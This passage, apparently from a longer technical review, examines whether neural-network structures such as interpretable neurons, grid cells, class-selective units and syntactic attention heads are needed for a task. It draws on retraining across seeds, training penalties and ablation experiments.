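The essay also includes a retraining experiment on InceptionV1, an older vision network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced confusing neurons. If these judgments are sound, the confusing neurons were largely an artifact of the architecture, not something that recognising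 pictures requires.

### What neurons contribute

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still do the same thing each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

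In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts in different texts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. A single neuron can therefore have a clear role without being where the model stores a fact.

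In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs at a time. The model they used, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, they silenced a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

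The sparsity result is less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a simple description, explaining a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of them. Some of the apparent selectivity came from the experts. In two other models of this kind, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did.

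Neurons can also be used to steer a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that adding neurons' output vectors works about as well as trained steering methods. The vectors therefore affect behaviour, but combinations of neurons could still be equally good units, or better ones.

The optimizer may still contribute to this tidiness. In a feed-forward block, φ acts on the same axes along which Adam adjusts its steps, so either could encourage concepts to line up with neurons. Researchers could separate the two by training matched models with Adam and OrthoAdam and auditing their neurons in the same way. If the neurons were equally interpretable in both models, Adam's dependence on the axes would not be the reason they are interpretable.

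## Repeating training from different random starts

Networks that differ only in their random seed are like individuals of one species, which can also differ in structure. Some squirrel monkeys, for example, have ocular dominance columns and others lack them. If all the training runs perform equally well, a structure that only some of them develop is not required for that performance.

A structure that appears in every run may still be unnecessary, because all the runs share an architecture, a data set and an optimizer, and may share the artifacts these produce. For example, training more seeds with the same set-up would not have shown that language models don't need massive activations.

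A few runs are also weak evidence about the set-up itself. If a share *q* of all runs would lack the structure, the chance that *n* runs all have it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With five runs, this chance is still 5% when *q* is 45%, while with 96 runs it is 5% when *q* is only 3%.

### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's hidden activations can vary while its output stays the same. They analysed networks with two linear layers, in which an input *x* produces the hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x* and the output *W*₂*h*. Take any invertible matrix *Q*, and replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The output becomes

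*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

which is the same as before, but the hidden activations have changed from *h* to *Qh*. Reordering units and rotating axes are special cases that preserve the angles between hidden vectors. Most choices of *Q* do not.

For example, suppose a network copies two inputs to two outputs, and both weight matrices are the identity. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have perpendicular hidden vectors. If the first matrix is replaced with *Q*, whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), and the second with *Q*⁻¹, whose rows are (1, −10) and (0, 10), the hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). These are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, but the second layer still converts them to (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher who compared only the hidden activations would think the two networks did different things, although they give the same output for every input.

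A network can give the same answers with almost any arrangement of its hidden activations. For a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the training images did not change.

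### What ties a representation to the task

Training does not normally produce hidden activations that form the shape of an elephant, so Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would favour a representation that reflects the task. Noise in the input does not favour one, because with noise ξ the output is *W*₂*W*₁(*x* + ξ), which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Performance on new data also depends only on this product, so it does not constrain the hidden activations either.

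Noise in the weights does. If Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are random errors in the two layers, the output is wrong by

*W*₂Ξ₁*x* + Ξ₂*W*₁*x* + Ξ₂Ξ₁*x*

The first term grows with the second layer's weights, and the second term with the hidden activations. When the noise in each layer is scaled suitably, the expected loss depends on the solution only through

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²

where *X* holds all the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In the example, this is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 2.01 + 201 = 203.01 for the altered one. The altered network needs weights of 10 to separate two almost parallel vectors, and those weights magnify any error in the first layer.

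The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same hidden vectors, apart from rotations and reflections. The training data therefore determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, and conclude that robustness to weight noise produces them while robustness to input noise does not. Simulations with nonlinear networks trained on digits gave similar results. For instance, adding units with no outgoing connections left the output unchanged but made the network more sensitive to weight noise.

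The theory also explains how runs could agree without the task requiring it. Weight decay favours solutions with the smallest possible weights, and these also have a fixed set of similarities. If several runs with weight decay develop the same representation, the optimizer may be the reason.

### Do different runs learn the same features?

Early results were mixed. In 2016, Yixuan Li and colleagues found that differently initialised networks shared some core features but not some rarer ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of neurons in image-recognition networks. They counted two groups as matching if each neuron's activations were close to a weighted sum of the activations in the other group. In most convolutional layers of deep networks, almost no neurons belonged to matching groups.

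Layers near the output sometimes matched well, but Wang and colleagues thought this was because the networks gave nearly the same answers. They attributed the similarity near the input to the shared images and the small number of weights in each early filter. These matches may therefore be weak evidence about what the networks learned in between.

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or whether their measure was unsuitable. The measure is strict because activity the task doesn't need can prevent a neuron from matching. Schiffman found nearly identical cores in transformers with very different weights after setting aside the directions the computation did not need.

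Superposition can also hide features that two networks share. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of two networks that represent the same features. One has a separate neuron for each feature, while each neuron in the other mixes three features equally. The best match between their neurons has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

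Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair mixed their shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. In the two larger sizes, SAEs brought out the shared features, and their latents matched much better than neurons did. In the smallest size the match became worse, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common.

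Longon and colleagues then compared image-recognition networks trained from different seeds. SAEs improved the match at both layers tested in a vision transformer. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, the SAEs improved it at a deep layer but worsened it at an intermediate one. They acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of recovering shared features, because the networks' true features are unknown.

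SAEs themselves vary from seed to seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of the same GPT-2 model, so any differences come from the SAEs rather than the model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

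Stable features, which reappeared at least 95% of the time, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features, which reappeared at most 5% of the time, were active less than half as often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for the difference in activity by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable features still did far more damage.

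The unstable features were more than noise. Their directions occupied a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable features, and this part was similar across SAEs. The SAEs seem to have found the same region but split it into different directions. The overlap alone is weak evidence for this, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and regions that large overlap considerably by chance. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which chance overlap would not explain.

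Stability also depends on the size of the SAE. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that SAEs with 15 latents shared 93.3% of their features across five seeds, compared with about 30% in an earlier study of large SAEs. A small SAE gives a coarser description, which is easier to reproduce but not necessarily a better account of what the network uses. An unstable feature may also belong to a stable region that the network uses.

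### The same picture from two networks

Changing the training method can produce larger differences than changing the seed. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network maps a pixel's position to its colour, so a single picture shows the network's behaviour on every input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues converted it to a standard layered design, then trained a second network with the same design by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

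The two networks produce effectively identical pictures, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network builds the skull from irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

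The trained network might look disordered only because its neurons are the wrong axes to examine. To test this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at its principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions. The disorder persisted, while the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation of the axes is unlikely to explain the disorder.

Drawing a symmetric picture therefore does not require symmetric hidden neurons. Such neurons may still help if the network must later produce variations of the picture, so whether a structure is required depends on which abilities count as part of the task. However, the comparison is weak evidence about how much ordinary training runs differ, because visitors to Picbreeder may have favoured networks whose pictures varied in appealing ways, whereas gradient descent trained the second network only to copy one picture.

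### A large pattern is not necessarily an important one

Even a regularity that appears in every run can mislead us about what a network does. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The features were statistically independent, and each determined one output.

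The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature could predict. Averaged over ten seeds, the easy feature accounted for far more variance than the hard one. In one of the networks, the two largest principal components separated the inputs only by the easy feature, so a plot of those components would make it look as if the network ignored the hard feature.

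For example, suppose one hidden unit represents the easy feature as ±10 and another represents the hard feature as ±1. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 0.1 and the second by 1, both features affect the output equally, but the easy feature accounts for about 99% (100/101) of the two units' combined variance.

Learning order explains some of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank, but the easy feature still took up more variance. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output also tended to take up more variance. These biases appeared with several architectures and optimizers, though some combinations weakened or reversed them.

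The variance a feature takes up is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses it. This can also mislead comparisons between networks, or between a network and a brain, since two systems can look similar mainly because of their easy features.

### Grid cells in networks that track position

The longest dispute over whether training produces a particular structure concerns grid cells. These cells were discovered in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex of the rat brain. Each one fires whenever the animal reaches one of many points arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells occur in groups called modules, and the cells in a module have the same lattice, but shifted relative to one another. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

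In 2018, two groups trained recurrent networks to track position from velocity. Cueva and Wei's network developed units that were active at locations forming a square grid. Banino and colleagues reported units with hexagonal grids, but in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that Banino's units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise.

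Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular grids. They trained networks to report position through simulated place cells, which in the brain's hippocampus fire at particular locations. The design of these targets determined the result in three different architectures:

| Place-cell targets | Hidden activity or weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | Unrestricted | Square grid |
| Bump with an inhibitory surround | Unrestricted | Irregular, roughly periodic |
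| Bump with an inhibitory surround | Cannot be negative | Hexagonal grid |

Their theory treats each hidden unit's map of the arena as a sum of waves. A broad bump contains mostly long waves. Subtracting a wider bump removes the longest ones and leaves a band of intermediate wavelengths, which sets the spacing of the grid. Three waves of equal length at 60° can add up to a hexagonal pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, whereas two perpendicular waves have peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Requiring activity to be non-negative therefore favours the hexagonal pattern.

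Sorscher and colleagues concluded that such grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate under simple biological constraints. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, had already challenged this kind of claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimizers, targets and seeds. Most estimated their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few contained even one unit with a high grid score. Networks that output position as coordinates, or as simple bumps without a surround, did not develop grids.

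Even targets with a surround did not reliably produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier code adjusted the heights of the two bumps in a way the papers had not described, and that giving the bumps equal heights did not produce grids. In a search of the settings where the theory predicted grids, one run did as well as the original targets, but two others with the same settings and different seeds did not. Giving the place cells varied sizes and several firing locations, as real ones have, also eliminated the grids without making the networks worse at tracking position.

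When grids did appear, the width of the target bumps set the spacing of the grids, and almost every network had only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had built the grids into the targets. The share of networks with grids isn't meaningful in itself because it depends on which settings one includes, but thousands of networks succeeded without grids, which shows that this task does not require them.

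This report relies on the critics' account of the reply from Sorscher's group, given in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). According to that paper, Sorscher's group described the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already explained the critics' results. The group also reported that grids survived changes in the width of the targets, and offered new code that produced square grids from simple bumps.

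Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas grids often disappeared over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres. The square grids depended on randomly silencing half the units during training, together with particular learning rates and optimizers. Removing these features eliminated the grids but did not harm position tracking. They objected mainly to the choice of target, rather than to tuning itself. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they went further and suggested that biological grid cells probably originate differently from those in trained networks.

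The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about how to describe them. Sorscher and colleagues themselves say that hexagonal grids require the surround and the ban on negative activity. Their networks could track position without that ban. One of their three architectures received no velocity signal and did no path integration but still developed hexagonal grids. In these models, the grids come from the targets and constraints, and path integration is neither sufficient nor necessary for them.

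Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, agree that the target is the more serious problem. They argue that the need for precise settings is not a decisive objection, because a brain could have those settings. But a simple bump fits real place cells better than a bump with a surround does.

Their review also suggests that path integration explains why the grid cells in a real module all share one orientation, which their hexagonal shape does not explain. Models without path integration typically produce grids in two orientations, 30° apart, and adding it aligns them. If every cell in a module has the same lattice, a step north always shifts activity to the same neighbouring cell, wherever the animal is. Cells that fired at several unrelated locations could also encode position, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for each combination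 of cells.

Experiments suggest that animals do use grid cells in this way. Dorrell and Whittington cite one in which removing a type of receptor from areas near the hippocampus disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration, but left other spatially selective cells intact. Sorscher and colleagues are more cautious, because it is hard to affect grid cells without affecting the rest of the entorhinal cortex.

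Animals may therefore use grid cells without needing them for path integration alone. A harder version of the task could still require them. Schaeffer and colleagues expect grids to arise more naturally when a network must also encode positions precisely with limited resources, as do Dorrell and Whittington. A small arena requires little of this, so training networks with few units to navigate much larger spaces, without a surround in the targets, would be a better test of whether grids are needed.

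## Following a structure through training and preventing it from forming

A network may rely on a structure while it is learning and keep it after the structure stops being useful. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that researchers miss such cases because they usually study only finished models. Saphra compares their explanations to the stories people told about animals' traits before they knew about evolution.

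The essay draws on biology for several possible histories of a structure. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have been a precondition for something else, as light-sensitive cells were for complex eyes. It may have competed with another structure, or it may be a side effect that never had a use. These histories can be hard to tell apart in a finished network, even with ablation, because suddenly removing a structure can itself do damage.

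Saphra concedes that watching a network train cannot establish causes and that interventions are needed to do so. Researchers have therefore also changed the training to stop a structure from forming.

### Penalising class selectivity

Saphra's main example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview from 2025, is the units in image-recognition networks that respond mostly to one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to develop such units. They measured a unit's selectivity as

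*SI* = (μ₍max₎ − μ₍rest₎)/(μ₍max₎ + μ₍rest₎)

where μ₍max₎ is its average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ₍rest₎ is its average for all other classes. For example, a unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then trained networks with the loss

*L* = *L*₍task₎ + β × (average *SI*)

A positive β discourages selectivity and a negative β encourages it. The average leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different seeds at each value of β. They trained ResNet18 to classify small images from Tiny ImageNet, and the other two architectures on a simpler task with ten categories.

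| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | +2 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 2.5-fold | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% in ResNet18 at β = −5. These tasks therefore require much less selectivity than networks normally develop. Saphra says in the interview that preventing selective neurons improves performance, but this held only for ResNet18, and only up to a point.

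A penalty can also hide a structure from the measure without removing it. Suppose one unit has activation *c*, which is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another has activation *d*, which is the reverse. Both units have a selectivity of 1. If training replaces them with units that compute 2*c* + *d* and *c* + 2*d*, the first averages 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and its selectivity falls to 1/3. But the next layer can still recover *c* exactly by doubling the first activation, subtracting the second and dividing by three.

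Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. In the example, that maximum would stay at 1. In their networks it fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had removed some selectivity instead of only mixing it across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the networks probably kept much of their selectivity there in combinations of units.

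### Useful early, unnecessary later

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a larger network, ResNet-50, and a much larger set of pictures. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures), then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off. A strong penalty (β = 20) lowered accuracy throughout training if it applied from the start, but did almost no harm if it began after the first epoch or later.

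Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selectivity in the finished network is left over from a brief period when learning depended on it. There is good evidence that the finished network can do without it, since a penalty applied late in training removed much of it with little harm. The evidence that learning depended on it earlier is weaker. A penalty with β = 1 made little difference even when applied from the start, and a strong one might disrupt an untrained network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Networks also recovered slowly when the penalty ended after a few epochs. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property would show how much of the harm comes from the penalty itself.

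### Attention that follows syntax

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and others (2023) studied a similar question in BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. They call this syntactic attention structure, and measured it by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest attention link joined a word to the word it depends on grammatically.

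They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of 67,000 pairs of sentences. A model passes an item if it rates "These patients do respect themselves" as more likely than the same sentence with "himself", so guessing scores 50%. To date a sudden change in either measure *f*, they looked for the training step *t* at which its slope increased most, the maximum of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

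In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.

To test whether the grammar depended on the attention, Chen and colleagues added a penalty, λΣγ, to the loss. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in any head, summed over both directions. A negative λ encourages the structure.

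| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

With suppression throughout training, neither the attention nor the grammar scores showed their usual jump. After brief suppression, the attention rose sooner and more sharply than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. This advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

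The results also depended on when suppression ended. The suppressed models showed a separate, earlier drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, when they seem to have learned to use more distant words. Models did worst if the penalty ended during this drop. If the penalty ended well afterwards, syntactic attention never made its usual jump. Chen and colleagues infer that the two strategies compete, and that a model that has adopted one does not readily switch to the other.

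They also conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for the ordinary models. At 300,000 steps, they scored about half as far above guessing as the ordinary models, though with only three runs each these averages are uncertain by about 5 points. The penalty also discourages attention to some of the most informative words in a sentence, which could harm a model whether or not it has specialised heads. A fairer comparison would penalise attention between unlinked words that are equally far apart and equally useful for prediction.

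Part of the structure could also survive in a form that adds little to the penalty. If one head gives a linked word a weight of 0.8, spreading this evenly over eight heads cuts that direction's contribution to γ from 0.8 to 0.1 but leaves the total attention unchanged. This might explain some of the grammar that the suppressed models retained.

### What timing can show

When a structure appears just before an ability, the ability may depend on it, or both may depend on something else the model has just learned. Chen and colleagues have better evidence than a single coincidence in timing. Changing when they lifted the penalty on syntactic attention also changed when that attention appeared, and the jump in grammatical ability still came after it. A shared cause could produce the same result only if the penalty delayed that cause too.

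Induction heads show that the time at which a structure forms can be misleading evidence of its function. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form abruptly, just as models become much better at using their context, and suggested that the heads drive a wide range of abilities to learn from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model with 1 billion weights while leaving out of the loss every token that a model could predict by copying from an earlier repetition, which excluded 31.7% of the training text.

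The model became much worse at copying. After 5,000 steps it could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out. Şahin and colleagues then tested tasks that a model cannot normally solve by copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". At the end of training, the model averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model 20.6%. When they kept the correct answer out of the examples, the model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both had acquired the ability at about the same time.

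These tasks therefore don't depend on the sudden improvement in copying, although they might still depend on the remaining induction heads, which were fewer and weaker. The main comparison used only one seed for each kind of training. But the design has an advantage over a penalty on attention, because it removes the reward for copying without penalizing any attention pattern, so training doesn't favor disguised forms of the pattern.

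A structure that appears when a model gains an ability may not be the one the finished model uses for it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows how Pythia models learn to choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Across ten seeds of a model with 410 million weights, median accuracy reached 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and was 91.7% at the end. In a larger Pythia model with similarly stable accuracy, two attention heads carried the information about the subject early in training, but a different head did later.

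The neurons changed less than the heads. Yao and colleagues estimated that they had to alter 42 neurons at the subject to control at least half of the larger model's preference for the right verb at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, but 20 neurons were in all three sets. A researcher who relied only on timing would have attributed the ability to the two early heads, which may now be vestigial unless they serve another function.

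A structure can also form long before anything uses it. For example, the number-selective units in Paik's untrained networks exist before the networks learn any ability that could depend on them.

### Comparing structure and behaviour across runs

A single finished model has many structures and many abilities, and any two of them could occur together by accident. Saphra also recommends using the random variation between training runs. If runs with the same settings differ in both a structure and a behaviour, and the two keep occurring together, chance is an unlikely explanation. Few models besides Pythia allow this comparison, because most developers don't release several seeds or intermediate stages of training, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges.

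In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann, Saphra and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every string in training was either correctly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy. Strings such as )(, which have equal numbers but are not correctly nested, then showed which rule each network had learned.

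Li and colleagues tried to predict each network's rule from its attention on ordinary strings. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. The head was not essential, since 32% of the networks that followed this rule lacked one.

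The number of layers and the weight decay could explain part of this association, because they affect which rule a network learns. Li and colleagues tested this on networks they had not used to fit their predictors. In pairs where only one network followed the nesting rule, predictions based on the head picked out that network 85% of the time, and predictions based only on the training settings did so 95% of the time. For combinations of settings that were not in the fitting data, accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance, using the settings alone, but was still 73% using the head. The association also held among networks with the same settings.

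A second set of 79 language models, which learned to turn statements into questions, differed essentially only in random seed. Of the models with a similar head, 76% followed the grammatical rule instead of a simpler one based on word order. But the published figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models followed the grammatical rule, so the head's presence only modestly helps predict which rule a model follows.

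Even a strong correlation does not show that a network uses the structure. When Li and colleagues forced the parenthesis networks to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, while networks with another type followed it more often. In the question-forming models, the same change to the predictive heads had almost no effect. Some of these heads may be side effects of learning the rule.

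The lack of a correlation can also mislead. Across 25 BERT runs, Chen and colleagues found no relation between the strength of syntactic attention and grammar scores, although suppressing this attention lowered the scores. Perhaps every run had enough of it that more made no difference.

The parenthesis networks also contain a possible vestigial structure that still affects behaviour. Of the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. The same 18 networks classified ordinary strings almost perfectly, although this shortcut alone would misclassify half of the incorrect ones. Many other single-layer networks seemed to use the shortcut temporarily during training, and none of the single-layer networks trained with weight decay kept it.

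Li and colleagues suggest that the 18 networks learned the shortcut early and later learned to override it, but only on the kinds of strings they saw in training. In that case, a structure that a network no longer needs for its training task could still control what it does with unusual inputs. Their evidence comes from behaviour, and they did not locate the shortcut in the weights. If they are right, removing it should leave networks that simply count.

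## Removing or editing a structure in a finished network

A researcher who removes a structure, such as the suspected shortcut in the parenthesis networks, has to choose replacement values for its units, because a unit always has some value. That choice can change the result.

### Replacing an activation

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input. Suppose a unit's activation is 11 for pictures of cats and 9 for pictures of dogs, and the next layer subtracts 10 and uses the sign of the result. Mean ablation makes the result 0, which removes only the information about the animal. Resampling ablation makes it 1 or −1, sometimes for the wrong animal. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, so the result is −10, a value that never normally occurs. Zeroing the massive activations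 in LLaMA2-7B also removed a constant.

Fixing a unit at its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found this in networks that classify small images. A likely reason is that many units output 0 on most inputs. If a unit is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes.

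Activation patching is a form of resampling in which the replacement activation comes from a deliberately chosen input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving one component's activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information about the landmark or its location. This specific change is more informative than a drop in accuracy because few other hypotheses predict it.

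Steering adds a vector to the activations, or switches units on, and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. It shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but the network may never use that direction on its own.

Any large enough change will damage a network, so each of these interventions needs a control of the same size. For ablation, the control should remove the same number of units from the same layer and change the activations by the same total amount. Matching only the number of units can mislead, as it can when clamping massive activations. Suppose removing a candidate unit changes a layer's activations by a vector of length 50, while removing a random unit changes them by a vector of length 0.5. The candidate may do more damage only because its change is a hundred times larger. Adding a random vector of length 50 would be a fairer control.

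*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that masking under 2% of GPT-2's neurons, chosen for belonging to particular functional networks, did more harm than masking 15% at random. The random group is much larger, but its neurons may have been far less active. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from image-recognition networks and found that the size of a unit's weights, measured as the sum of their absolute values, helped predict how much damage its removal would do.

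### Do selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends more on units that respond mostly to one class. They measured each unit's selectivity with the index that Leavitt and Morcos later turned into a training penalty, and removed units one at a time. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classified small pictures, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may mislead researchers.

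Zhou and colleagues replied that average accuracy hides damage to specific classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to lower accuracy in the worst-affected class. With 365 classes, at least one will usually lose accuracy by chance, but chance does not explain why the affected classes matched what the units responded to.

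A unit's selectivity is still only loosely related to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest performance drop in any class, and many highly selective units have little importance. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that removing units eliminates only about 8% of a class's performance on average.

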